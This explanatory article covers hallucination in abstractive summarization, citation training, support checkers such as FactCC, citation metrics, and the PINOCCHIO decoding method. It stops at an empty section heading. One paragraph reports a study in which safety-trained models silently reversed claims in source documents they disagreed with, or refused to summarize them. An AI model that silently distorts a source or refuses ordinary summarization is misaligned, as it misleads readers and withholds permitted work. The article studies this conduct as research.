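# Training models to cite sources for the claims in summaries, compared with rule-based checks

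## Why summaries contain unsupported claims, and what a citation adds

Automatic summarization is the use of a computer to shorten a document while keeping its main content. Language models now do this by writing new sentences instead of copying them from the source, and some of what they write has no basis in the source. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination, and in summarization the word usually applies even if the statement is true.

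One remedy is to train the model to cite a document, passage or sentence as evidence for each claim. Another requires no additional training and applies hand-written rules, with manually set thresholds, to the model's output or internal signals to block text that looks unsupported. Citations give readers a source to look up, while rule-based checks at best give them a summary with fewer unsupported claims, or no text if the rules reject every candidate.

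Summarization models have long made claims that their sources don't support. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) collected one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles, written by four systems and by the journalists. Three annotators marked whatever the article did not support. They found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Most of these brought in material from outside the article, and over 90% of that material was wrong. Those systems are now long out of date, but newer models still make unsupported claims. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) scored 1,800 summaries of clinical trials written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that unsupported claims were the main failure of all three.

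### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the source document *x* and the summary so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The program appends a token, runs the model again, and goes on until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole summary *y* is therefore a product:

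$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position *t* and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Training on human-written summaries makes each token of the human text more probable. Maynez and colleagues point out that this objective does not necessarily reward a model for keeping to the source. A wrong surname, for example, may count as only one bad token among thirty good ones. Where the human summaries themselves contain facts missing from the article, the model learns to add such facts too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that evaluations later add to the problem, because most give a guess a better expected score than an admission of uncertainty. Their argument concerns factual errors in general, so it only partly explains the errors a model makes when the source is in its input.

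A decoding method uses these probabilities to choose tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time. Beam search keeps *k* partial texts, extends each by every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the *k* most probable results. Suppose a model is summarizing a notice about a bridge, with *k* = 2. After one step the beam holds "The" (probability 0.5) and "Alder" (0.4). The best continuations are "Alder Bridge" at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, "The bridge" at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and "The council" at 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the beam keeps the first two. Greedy decoding would have chosen "The" at the first step and missed "Alder Bridge", the more probable opening.

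Implementations of beam search differ in when they stop. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search*, showed that the common software libraries set finished texts aside, stop once there are *k* of them, and return the best. The textbook version waits until every text in the beam has ended. With only this difference between them, the libraries' version scored 34.4 on a standard word-overlap measure and the textbook version scored 33.1, using the summarization model BART on BBC articles with a beam of six.

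Beam search doesn't check whether the source supports the text, so every candidate it keeps may be fluent but invented. It does keep several candidates at each step, which lets a rule reject one and allow another. Chat models often use sampling instead, which draws each next token at random according to its probability and keeps no other candidates. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) ran ChatGPT and GPT-4 this way in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*.

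### True, supported, relied upon

The bridge notice is invented, and it has three passages. Passage A: "Alder Bridge closed to lorries on 3 March after engineers found cracks in two supports." Passage B: "The council has £2 million for repairs." Passage C: "Repairs start in May." Suppose that passage B contains a misprint and the real sum is £3 million. A model writes this summary:

| Sentence | Cites | Does the notice support it? | Is it true? |
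|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Bridge closed to lorries on 3 March. | A | Yes | Yes |
| The council has £2 million for repairs. | B | Yes | No |
| Two supports have cracks, and repairs start in May. | A and C | Yes | Yes |
| The bridge dates from 1931. | B | No | Yes |

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for whether a source supports a claim. A sentence *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary listener would affirm "According to *P*, *s*". The source doesn't have to state the claim directly, as long as the claim can be inferred from it. For example, a source that gives George Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out. The test deliberately leaves aside whether the source is right, so a supported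 claim can still be false.

Researchers have disagreed about the 1931 case. One of the BBC articles, about a London mayoral race, never gives the year of the election, but the journalist's summary and one model's summary both correctly included "2016". Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions if they are factual and improve the summary. In *TRUE*, Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) judged summaries only against the input text, because judgements of truth vary with the judge's knowledge and beliefs. This stricter rule is the practical one for citation, because no passage in the source can be cited for a fact that comes from outside it.

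The distinction between true claims and supported ones matters more with newer models. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 940 pairs of documents built on identical templates. One document in each pair asserted a claim that fits what models have learned, and the other asserted a conflicting claim. Every model trained for safety or helpfulness reported the conflicting claim faithfully less often than the fitting one, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points, with refusals and hedged wording also counted as failures. The gap was widest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which summarized 66.7% of the conflicting documents as written. It refused to summarize 46.6% of the conflicting documents on safety-related subjects, which a reader can at least see. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, was worse in this respect because, after one stage of preference training, it silently reversed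 the claim in 46.9% of such documents. The reversed claims may be truer than the originals, but the source documents don't support them.

Reliance is the hardest of the three to determine. A citation is faithful only if the model relied on the cited text, and agreement alone does not show that it did. The first sentence about the bridge agrees with passage A, but the model might have written it from news reports in its training data and cited passage A because it matched. One test is to change the date in passage A to 5 March and run the model again. If the summary still gives 3 March, the model did not take the date from the passage. Gao, Yen and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions without any passages, then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. On one set of questions, the attached passage supported about 27% of the sentences, even though ChatGPT had written them all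 without seeing it.

### What a support checker does

A support checker automates the according-to test. It takes a source passage and a claim, and returns a yes or no, or a score from 0 to 1, for whether the passage supports the claim. Such checkers grew out of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, and papers also call them entailment models or factual consistency models. Given passage B, a good checker returns yes for the sentence about £2 million and no for the sentence about 1931, regardless of the bridge's real age.

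Honovich and colleagues compared twelve automatic methods for checking whether one text supports another, using eleven collections of human-labelled texts. Large NLI models did well, as did methods that generate questions from one text and try to answer them from the other. Every approach struggled with long inputs, which is a problem for summarization because the source is usually long. A citation helps the checker by narrowing the comparison from a whole document to a passage or two. However, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), from the company Vectara, reports that both trained detectors and general language models acting as judges still have trouble identifying hallucinations accurately.

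### Where a remedy can act

A developer can intervene earliest when choosing the training data. Removing example summaries that contain unsupported claims gives the model fewer of them to imitate, and this step doesn't involve citations.

Developers train models to cite in two main ways, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training an existing model on examples of the output they want, with citations included, so the model learns to predict citation marks as it does any other token. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example outputs. The model writes something, a person or a program gives it a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Aly, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*, describe reinforcement learning from human feedback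 as expensive and typically more brittle than supervised fine-tuning. Researchers also seem to prefer supervised fine-tuning in practice. In a survey of 134 papers, *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) found that 45% trained a model in some way, most often with this method.

A check during writing intervenes between tokens and doesn't change the model's parameters. It can stop a bad claim before the rest of the summary builds on it, but it has to work from an unfinished sentence and usually needs access to the candidate texts or to signals inside the model.

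Citations can also be added after a text is written, and this works with any model. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that generates questions about a finished text, searches the web for each one, and edits the text where it disagrees with what the search finds. In one of the worked examples that the system follows, the text says that a person's nostrils switch every 45 minutes during sleep, but an article says about two hours, so the figure is changed. Where the text and an article already agree, the system keeps the wording and records the article as evidence, even though the article wasn't used to write the text.

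### Scoring the citations

The usual measures of citation quality come from ALCE, the benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced in 2023. A system receives a question, retrieves 100-word passages, and writes an answer in which each sentence may cite up to three passages. The function φ(*C*, *s*) equals 1 if a support checker finds that the passages *C* together support the sentence *s*, and 0 otherwise.

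*Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1.

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that contribute support. A citation *c* scores 1 if its sentence *s* has passed the recall test and *c* is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it does not support the sentence alone (φ(*c*, *s*) = 0) and the remaining citations together do (φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1).

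ALCE reports the two separately. Later work, such as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), combines them into citation F1, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The bridge summary has four sentences, and the cited passages support three, so recall is 75%. It has five citations. The one on the 1931 sentence earns no credit because the cited passage doesn't support that sentence. The other four count, including the two on the third sentence, which needs both passages. Precision is 4/5, or 80%, and F1 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.75 / 1.55, or about 77%. If the model had also cited passage B for the date of the closure, recall would stay at 75% and precision would drop to 4/6, or about 67%. In both cases, the false £2 million figure gets full credit for recall and precision.

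These scores include the checker's errors. Gao, Yen and colleagues compared the checker with human annotators and found it 85.1% accurate for recall judgements and 77.6% for precision. It is less accurate for precision because it has no category for partial support, so it marks down some citations that a person would accept. Using the checker to choose outputs also inflates their scores. When the researchers drew four answers from ChatGPT for each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall, recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9% by the checker's measure, but from 74.7% to 79.3% by human annotators' judgements. Two systems can also have nearly the same F1 but differ in recall and precision. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B citing its own answers had an F1 of 59.7, with recall of 61.4 and precision of 58.1. A small citation model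 working on the same answers had an F1 of 59.8, with recall of 54.8 and precision of 65.9.

AutoAIS, a related measure, has several versions that automate the test of Rashkin and colleagues. Gao, Dai and colleagues take the highest checker score that any single piece of evidence achieves for each sentence, then average over the sentences. The third bridge sentence would score badly on this formula because it needs two passages, but it passes in ALCE. Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, test only sentences that carry citations, each against all the passages it cites. They leave out sentences with no citation, which ALCE counts as failures. Two AutoAIS scores are comparable only if they were calculated with the same formula.

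### Answers and summaries

Much of the evidence on citation comes from systems that answer questions using retrieved passages. Fierro and colleagues treat this task as query-focused summarization, in which a model condenses a set of relevant passages into a text that answers a question. Their main dataset, AQuAMuSe, pairs real search queries with web passages and with target summaries from Wikipedia. Writing a sentence and citing the passage behind it is much the same in question answering and summarization. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, studied short answers because they are the simplest case, with the working hypothesis that progress there would extend to longer and more complex text. Schreieder and colleagues, however, warn that methods and measures developed mainly around question answering may fit newer tasks poorly.

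One reason for caution is that a poor result may come from the search program. The five passages that Gao, Yen and colleagues could fit into ChatGPT's input contained only 56.8% of the expected answers on one set of questions. An ordinary summarizer receives its whole source, but it has no question to guide it when choosing what to keep, and the document may be far longer than five short passages.

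A model's memory also plays a different role in question answering than in summarization. On questions from the web forum Reddit, ChatGPT covered 18.6% of the expected content when given no passages and 12.0% when given five. Knowledge from outside the passages can therefore improve an answer while making it harder to cite. This tradeoff doesn't arise when a summarizer's job is to report one document, because anything it adds from memory is a hallucination by the strict definition.

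## Learned support classifiers before citation training

In 2020, two groups of researchers trained classifiers specifically to check whether a source supports a summary. One group used its classifier to clean a summarizer's training examples. The other group's classifier checks each sentence of a finished summary and marks the part of the source it based its result on. Neither group trained the summarizer itself to cite sources.

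### Unsupported summaries in the training data

Training a summarizer can take hundreds of thousands of examples, so researchers usually collect existing texts that resemble summaries instead of paying people to write them. XSum, a collection of BBC articles, treats the introductory sentence of each article as its summary and the rest as the source, but the rest may not repeat the facts in that sentence. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9% of these human summaries, about the same share as in the output of the systems trained on them.

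King, Shen and colleagues (2022), who developed the rule-based system PINOCCHIO, explain in *Don't Say What You Don't Know* how a model could learn to add unsupported details. One XSum summary says that "Cheltenham Town have signed Hibernian striker Brian Graham on a free transfer", but the article never gives Graham's first name or position, or says that the transfer was free. In a sample of 43 summaries of player signings, all gave the player's full name and 88% gave his position. A model trained on them learns that a summary omits the position only about 12% of the time. If it gives "midfielder" a probability of 35%, it will write "midfielder" because that is more probable than leaving the position out, even though its own probabilities imply that the guess is probably wrong. For this article, BART wrote "midfielder Scott Graham on loan until the end of the season", getting the name, position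 and terms wrong. King and colleagues say that this account simplifies how a model chooses a whole summary, and that hallucination probably has other causes.

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) tests how noisy training data affects the factuality of summaries. The researchers divided XSum's training examples into about 50,000 clean ones and 150,000 noisy ones, whose summaries contained names or other entities missing from the article. They then trained models on different mixtures of the two, keeping the total number of examples fixed. As the share of noisy examples rose, the models produced fewer factual entities. Their scores on ROUGE, the standard measure of word overlap with a human summary, also rose, probably because the human summaries used for testing contain the same kind of unsupported detail.

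Maynez and colleagues also counted summaries that misrepresent something the article does say. They found such errors in 7.4% of the journalists' summaries and 16.9% to 19.9% of the systems' summaries. Bad examples don't fully explain the systems' higher rate, so cleaner data would not necessarily prevent these errors.

### Filtering out unsupported headlines

*Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation* (Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki, 2020) studies models that write headlines. The usual English dataset for this, Gigaword, pairs a news article's headline with the article's first sentence, which has on average less than 7% of the article's words. One model trained on Gigaword was given a sentence from an August article, about home sales and a tax credit that "expires this fall", and wrote a headline about sales in November.

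The researchers first asked three people to judge whether each of 1,000 opening sentences supported its headline. The judges accepted loose paraphrase, so "69,700 local people to work" supported "70,000 employees". A sentence about a British promoter signing three boxers did not support a headline that called the boxers foreign. By majority vote, 70.3% of the opening sentences supported their headlines, compared with 92.8% of the full articles. On JAMUL, a Japanese dataset, the first three sentences supported 61.4% of headlines and the full articles 94.2%. Most of the headlines that the opening sentences did not support were therefore supported by later parts of the article, which the model would never see.

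Giving the model full articles would have solved most of the problem. Matsumaru and colleagues decided against it because training would cost more, longer inputs might make the headlines worse, and the Japanese training corpus included only the first three sentences of each article. Instead, they deleted the unsupported pairs, which required a checker that could process millions of pairs.

For English, they took a version of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, that other researchers had fine-tuned for natural language inference, and fine-tuned it further on 761 of their labelled pairs. It was right on 91.7% of 179 test pairs, while always answering yes would have been right on about 75% of the labelled pairs. For Japanese, they collected five labels for each of 12,000 new pairs and kept the pairs on which at least four people agreed, a little over half. The Japanese checker was 83.9% accurate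 on test pairs from this clearer subset, so it may do worse on ordinary pairs.

The researchers then used the checkers to filter the training data. The English checker kept 2.7 million pairs, or 71%, close to the share that people had judged supported. The Japanese one kept only 49%, well below the 61.4% that people had accepted on JAMUL. The Japanese checker may have rejected many good pairs, although the training corpus may also be worse than JAMUL. To restore the original amount of data, the researchers generated new headlines for the articles whose headlines they had deleted. They then trained headline models on the original data, the filtered data, and the filtered data with generated headlines added.

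| Test set | Training data | ROUGE-1 | Supported, by the checker | Truthful, by a human judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | Original | 35.80 | 85.78% | 77.06% |
| Gigaword | Filtered | 35.24 | 91.50% | Not tested |
| Gigaword | Filtered and refilled | 35.85 | 93.56% | 85.32% |
| JAMUL | Original | 48.08 | 90.29% | 89.91% |
| JAMUL | Filtered | 46.08 | 95.67% | Not tested |
| JAMUL | Filtered and refilled | 45.62 | 96.26% | 92.66% |

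The checker's figures are biased towards the method because the same checker chose the training data. The human judgements avoid this problem but are few. One person judged 109 headlines per model on each test set, so the gains amount to nine more truthful headlines on Gigaword and three more on JAMUL. If the two models' headlines are treated as independent samples, the Gigaword gain is about 1.6 times its standard error and the JAMUL gain is smaller than its standard error. The gains are in the same direction as those in the noise experiment on XSum, but their size is uncertain. Nobody judged the headlines produced with filtering alone, so it is also unclear how much the generated headlines contributed.

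The method did not lower ROUGE scores on Gigaword. On JAMUL, ROUGE-1 fell by about two and a half points, and adding generated headlines lowered it slightly further. Matsumaru and colleagues suspect that the filter had left too little Japanese data for adding generated headlines to work.

The improved headlines are often just less specific. Given a sentence about militants who killed five men in a village, the original model wrote "Suspected Militants Kill Five in Kashmir", although the sentence names no place and the killings were elsewhere. The retrained model wrote "Suspected Muslim Militants Kill Five". The checker only filtered the training data, so the second headline comes with no score, warning or link to the source, and a reader can't tell that a checker was involved. A developer could look through the deleted pairs but couldn't learn from them why the model wrote a particular word.

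A mistake in the PINOCCHIO paper could wrongly suggest that this method involved citations. King and colleagues contrast their rules with a machine-learning method that removes training examples with unsupported summaries, and credit it to "Matsubara and Singh (2020)". The paper listed under those names is about identifying who wrote scientific papers, and its title begins with "Citations". The method King and colleagues describe matches that of Matsumaru and colleagues, whom they cite correctly in their introduction.

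### Deleting less

Throwing out a whole example because of one bad detail wastes the rest of it. According to *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022), filtering tends to make summaries more faithful but can make them less informative. Matsumaru and colleagues suggested removing only the unsupported words, and Goyal and Durrett (2021) did something similar in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. They left each human summary intact but had training skip the words that a checker marked as unsupported. The training objective becomes

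$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} M_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $M_t$ is 1 if the checker considers the word supported and 0 if not. In the Cheltenham summary, a good checker would set $M_t$ to 0 for "striker" and "Brian". The model would still learn from the rest of the sentence, but would get no credit for predicting those two words.

Seven people then judged each model's summaries of 50 XSum articles. On average, they judged 46.5% of the summaries factual when training used the support checker, compared with 37.4% for ordinary training and 39.1% for a method that uses no checker and ignores the examples that are hardest for the model to predict.

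Newer work applies the idea to large language models. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) used GPT-4o to mark the unsupported words in summaries by several models, then compared three ways to train on the marks. The most effective was unlikelihood training, which makes the marked words less probable instead of just skipping them. Other researchers have used checkers to decide which outputs to reward in training. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026), for example, discards pairs of summaries when its checkers give conflicting results about them.

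### FactCC: a checker that marks its evidence

In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2020) built FactCC, a model that checks finished summaries. It reads a whole article and one sentence of its summary, and classifies the sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the article. Human labels were expensive and unreliable, so they wrote a program to make the training examples.

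The program picks a sentence from a news article. The original sentence counts as consistent, and so does a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back into English. To make an inconsistent example, the program applies one of several rules:

- It swaps a name for another from the same article, so that "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux".
- It swaps a number or date in the same way, turning a debt of $12.6 million into one of $3.45 million.
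- It changes a pronoun, such as "his" to "your".
- It adds or removes a negation, turning "was predicted" into "wasn't predicted".

The program also repeats or drops random words in some sentences, so that the checker learns not to flag a sentence merely for clumsy wording. It produced 1,003,355 examples from CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, and about half of the examples were inconsistent. The researchers used these to fine-tune BERT, a pretrained language model with 110 million parameters.

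A second version, FactCCX, also learns to mark evidence. The program records which article sentence each claim came from and which words it altered, so those locations can serve as labels without extra annotation. FactCCX learns to predict the start and end of the relevant span in the article and of any error in the claim. In one case, an article about the blues musician B.B. King quoted a publicist, Angela Moore, as saying that he was home from hospital. The summary said "Angela Moore was back home resting and enjoying time with his grandchildren". FactCCX correctly rejected the sentence, marking a span of the article for comparison and the part of the claim it predicted was wrong.

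FactCCX is an early example of a model learning to choose evidence for a claim in a summary, and the span it marks gives the reader something to check. These spans differ from citations written by the summarizer in two ways. FactCCX also marks spans for claims it rejects, so a marked span is text to compare with the claim and does not necessarily support it. It also chooses the span after another model has written the summary, so the span doesn't show what the summarizer relied on. Because FactCCX selects a single continuous span, it would have difficulty with the sentence about cracked supports and repairs in May, which needs passages A and C of the bridge notice.

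Kryściński and colleagues had people check 100 summary sentences with and without the marks. In 91.75% of responses, the checkers called the marks in the article at least somewhat helpful. They took an average of 178 seconds per sentence with the marks and 225 without. Agreement between checkers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.157 to 0.253 with the marks, which is still low. Marks could also lead people to the same wrong answer, and the researchers did not report whether verdicts became more accurate.

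### How far to trust the verdict

The main test set for FactCC contains 503 summary sentences from models trained on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (2022) reports that 441 of these are consistent and 62 are not. A checker that approved every sentence would be right 88% of the time, so Kryściński and colleagues averaged the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent sentences, which gives such a checker 50%. By this measure, FactCC scored 72.65% and FactCCX 72.88%, while BERT trained on a general collection of inference examples scored only 51.39%. The 2019 preprint gives 74.15% for FactCC. The researchers later corrected misaligned examples and recomputed their results, which probably explains the difference.

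On XSum the order reversed. FactCC fell to 54.11%, barely better than chance, but the general inference model reached 59.92%. King and colleagues later found that FactCC's scores had essentially no correlation with their own annotators' ratings of XSum summaries.

The rules that create the errors in FactCC's training data help explain the drop. They take every replacement name and number from the article itself, whereas Goyal and Durrett found that 60% of BART's errors on XSum introduced material from outside the article. Goyal and Durrett trained a similar checker on rule-altered XSum sentences. It scored over 90% on new sentences altered by the same rules but 50.9% on real summaries. Training on 2,000 human-labelled examples instead raised the score to 65.6%, and a checker that also learned which words were wrong reached 78.7%. This last checker scored only 55.9% on CNN and *Daily Mail*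 summaries, so a checker's accuracy on one kind of summary does not reliably predict its accuracy on another.

Developers still train checkers on artificial errors, but now use language models to write more varied ones. *InFi-Check* (2026) describes 15,660 training examples in which each sentence of a claim links to the source sentences supporting it, so the evidence no longer has to be one continuous span. *Med-V1* (2026) presents a checker for medical claims, trained on 1.5 million artificial examples, that gives a verdict from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement) and a written explanation. Larger models can introduce a different error. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes research in which models judging whether a statement followed from a text relied on whether the statement appeared in their training data. A checker with this bias could approve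 the sentence dating Alder Bridge to 1931 simply because it is true.

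## PINOCCHIO: hand-written checks while the summary is written

Support checkers such as FactCC need many training examples, and they can fail on summaries unlike the ones they were trained on. In 2022, King and colleagues tried to do without such checkers. Their system, PINOCCHIO, leaves the summarization model BART unchanged and adds hand-written checks to its beam search. Each time BART proposes a token, PINOCCHIO checks for signs that the source supports it, such as a match with the part of the source that BART is drawing on. It rejects tokens with no such signs. If it keeps running out of acceptable tokens, it abstains, meaning that it produces no summary.

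### Rejecting tokens and backing up

PINOCCHIO keeps a list of rejected texts, which starts out empty. With a beam of size *B*, the search goes as follows:

1. Extend every text in the beam by every token in the vocabulary, leave out anything on the rejected list, and take the 2*B* most probable results.
2. Run the checks on each result, and add the ones that fail to the rejected list.
3. If any pass, keep the best *B* of them and go on to the next token.
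4. If none pass, reject the shorter texts they came from as well, remove the last token from every text in the beam, and return to step 1.
5. If step 4 has already happened a set number of times, stop without a summary.

If nothing ever fails, this is ordinary beam search.

Suppose BART is summarizing the notice about Alder Bridge with *B* = 2, and the beam holds "The bridge was built in" and "The bridge first opened in". The four most probable continuations are all years that don't appear in the notice. The program rejects all four, forbids both openings, and backs up to "The bridge was built" and "The bridge first opened". If the next continuations fail too, it backs up again, to "The bridge was" and "The bridge first". BART can then write "The bridge was closed", which passage A supports. Rejecting the years alone would not be enough, because BART has nothing supported to write after "built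 in".

### Eight checks, of which a token needs to pass one

Several of the checks use BART's attention, a set of weights over the source that BART recomputes for every new token. PINOCCHIO takes the five positions in the source with the highest weights, and a window of ten word pieces around each. These are the "attended passages" in the table.

| Group | A token passes if |
|---|---|
| Model confidence | It is one of BART's two most probable tokens, and the entropy of BART's prediction is below a threshold τ |
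| Model confidence | Of BART's ten most probable tokens, the number that match an attended passage is at least ½ × (10 − the number of stopwords among them) |
| Matching source text | The passage with the most attention contains the token |
| Matching source text | At least three of the five attended passages contain it |
| Matching source text | The passages that contain it have more than a third of the five passages' total attention |
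| Matching source text | Its similarity to some word in the attended passages is above 0.15 (this check excludes capitalized words and number words) |
| Common words | It is a stopword, such as "the" or "of" |
| Common words | It matches one of the top five predictions of RoBERTa, a separate language model |

Entropy measures how undecided BART is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

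Here *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.33 if BART gives one token 90% and another 10%, and 1.39 if it gives four tokens 25% each. On XSUM's BBC articles, where τ is 1.0, the first case would pass and the second would fail.

Passing one check is enough, so each additional check makes the system more permissive. In the first version of the paper, King and colleagues wrote that failing any check could lead to rejection, which sounds like the opposite rule, but in the later version they state explicitly that one pass is enough. On XSUM, one of their two main datasets, they switched off the stopword check to keep stopwords out of invented phrases. On the other, scientific concepts, they switched off the similarity check, and they lowered τ to 0.75 to keep the output closer to the source's wording.

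XSUM needed an extra rule for names. When an article refers to somebody as "Mr" or "Ms" and a surname, the human summary always gives a first name instead. BART has learned this pattern so well that it generates only first names at that point, so rejecting them leaves no words to choose from. PINOCCHIO therefore replaces an unsupported first name with "Mr" or "Ms", using a program called spaCy to recognize names. For real applications, King and colleagues recommend a gender-neutral title.

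A final filter removes finished summaries that took several backtracks (for example, more than two) and have high average entropy. In longer outputs, it also deletes sentences with entropy above 2.75.

### The footballer's position and first name

In the Cheltenham Town example, BART generated the phrase "midfielder Scott Graham" for a player the article describes as a "29-year-old Scot" named Graham. Neither the position nor the first name came from the article.

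The word "midfielder" isn't in the article, so the three checks that look for the token itself in the attended passages would fail. The other positions BART might propose aren't there either, so the check on its ten most probable tokens would probably fail too. If BART gives "midfielder" 35%, "striker" 25%, "defender" 20%, and two other positions 10% each, the entropy is about 1.5, so the remaining confidence check would also fail.

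The two remaining checks are easier to pass, and passing either would let the invented position through. The similarity threshold of 0.15 is low, since unrelated words score about 0 and identical ones 1. "Midfielder" might reach it if BART is attending to the word "football" in the article's last line. RoBERTa might also predict "midfielder", since it is a natural word to follow "have signed Hibernian".

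The article contains "Scot" and "Scottish" but not "Scott", so a whole-word search for the first name would find nothing. If the other checks also failed, the extra rule would produce "Mr Graham", which fits the article's use of "he" for him. King and colleagues print only BART's summary of this article, so it is unclear whether PINOCCHIO corrected either error.

The checks can also penalize accurate text. The article calls the player's old club "Hibs" and his new one "the Gloucestershire outfit". "Hibernian" and "Cheltenham Town" are correct, but neither matches the article's wording, so whether they are accepted depends on the more lenient checks or on BART's confidence.

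The examples that King and colleagues print show that matching words to the article prevents some errors but not others. In one, police in Northern Ireland said that some tablets were "as yet unidentified" and warned of "potential dangers". BART wrote that police had described them as "potentially lethal" ecstasy tablets, while PINOCCHIO correctly wrote that police had described an "unidentified" drug. In another, a spokesman for university employers expected a strike to have "minor impact and minimal student disruption". PINOCCHIO wrote that universities had warned of "minor disruption", combining two words from the article into a quotation that nobody had said.

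### Human ratings

King and colleagues had annotators rate each summary's fluency and how well the source supported it, from 1 (completely made up) to 5 (fully supported). The study used XSUM articles and a new task, scientific concept description, in which the model reads research papers about a concept and writes a short encyclopedia entry. The rated concepts came mostly from computer science.

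| Texts | System | Summaries written | Fully supported | Rated 4 or 5 for support | Mean support | Mean fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | BART | 282 | 28.7% | 70.9% | 3.91 | 4.79 |
| XSUM | PINOCCHIO | 211 | 42.2% | 82.0% | 4.19 | 4.65 |
| Concepts | BART | 268 | 20.9% | 55.2% | 3.61 | 4.54 |
| Concepts | PINOCCHIO | 207 | 39.6% | 76.8% | 4.08 | 4.34 |

These percentages leave out the inputs for which PINOCCHIO wrote nothing. To include them, King and colleagues calculated an F1 score. Precision is the share of written summaries that are fully supported, and recall is the share of requested ones. On XSUM, PINOCCHIO wrote about 89 fully supported summaries:

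$$\text{precision} = \frac{89}{211} = 0.422 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{89}{282} = 0.316 \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 89}{211 + 282} = 0.361$$

BART wrote a summary for every article, and about 81 of the 282 were fully supported, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.287. PINOCCHIO produced only about eight more fully supported summaries, but the number of flawed ones fell from about 201 to 122, mostly because it produced no summary for 71 articles. The gain was larger on concepts, where good outputs rose from about 56 to 82 and F1 rose from 0.209 to 0.345.

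The main claim in the paper's abstract is that PINOCCHIO improves consistency by an average of 68%. This figure refers to precision, which rose by 47% on XSUM and 89% on concepts. In the first version of the paper, King and colleagues described a nearly identical average as a gain in F1, but F1 rose by only 26% on XSUM and 65% on concepts.

The ratings also show roughly how much of PINOCCHIO's gain came from better text and how much from skipping hard inputs. On the XSUM articles that PINOCCHIO skipped, BART's summaries scored 0.44 points below BART's overall average. That implies an average of about 4.06 for BART on the other 211 articles, compared with 4.19 for PINOCCHIO. About half of PINOCCHIO's 0.28-point gain on XSUM therefore came from skipping articles that BART handled badly. By the same calculation, about four fifths of the gain on concepts came from better text.

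Only one annotator rated each output, except in a sample of 30 outputs per dataset that three annotators rated. In that sample, pairs of annotators gave the same support score 66% of the time on XSUM and 55% on concepts. They rarely disagreed outright about which system's summary was better, so the comparison between systems is more reliable than the individual scores. At least one published score seems too high. PINOCCHIO wrote that Northern Ireland's Hotels Federation and its tourism agency had urged a new strategy, and the annotator gave this 5 for support. In the article, only the federation urges one, while the agency says it expects one early the following year.

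The ratings show fewer unsupported claims with PINOCCHIO but slightly lower fluency, down 0.14 points on XSUM and 0.20 on concepts. King and colleagues think some loss of fluency is unavoidable because the checks steer BART away from the text it assigns the highest probability. *NTS-CoT* (2026), a paper on summarizing news timelines, argues that changing how a model chooses its words can produce incoherent sentences and even increase hallucination.

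Some of BART's fluency comes from stock phrases. In four test summaries, BART wrote that police had named someone who had died, a pattern that occurs 47 times in XSUM's training and validation data. None of the four was fully supported by its article. The researchers also gave BART nine invented reports of a fire, combining three made-up places with three types of building. All nine summaries got the location wrong, and eight mentioned arrests or people in hospital, which the reports did not. PINOCCHIO steers BART away from such patterns. This lowered the ROUGE-1 score on the same XSUM articles from 0.442 to 0.431, because the human summaries used for scoring follow the patterns too.

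### When PINOCCHIO writes nothing

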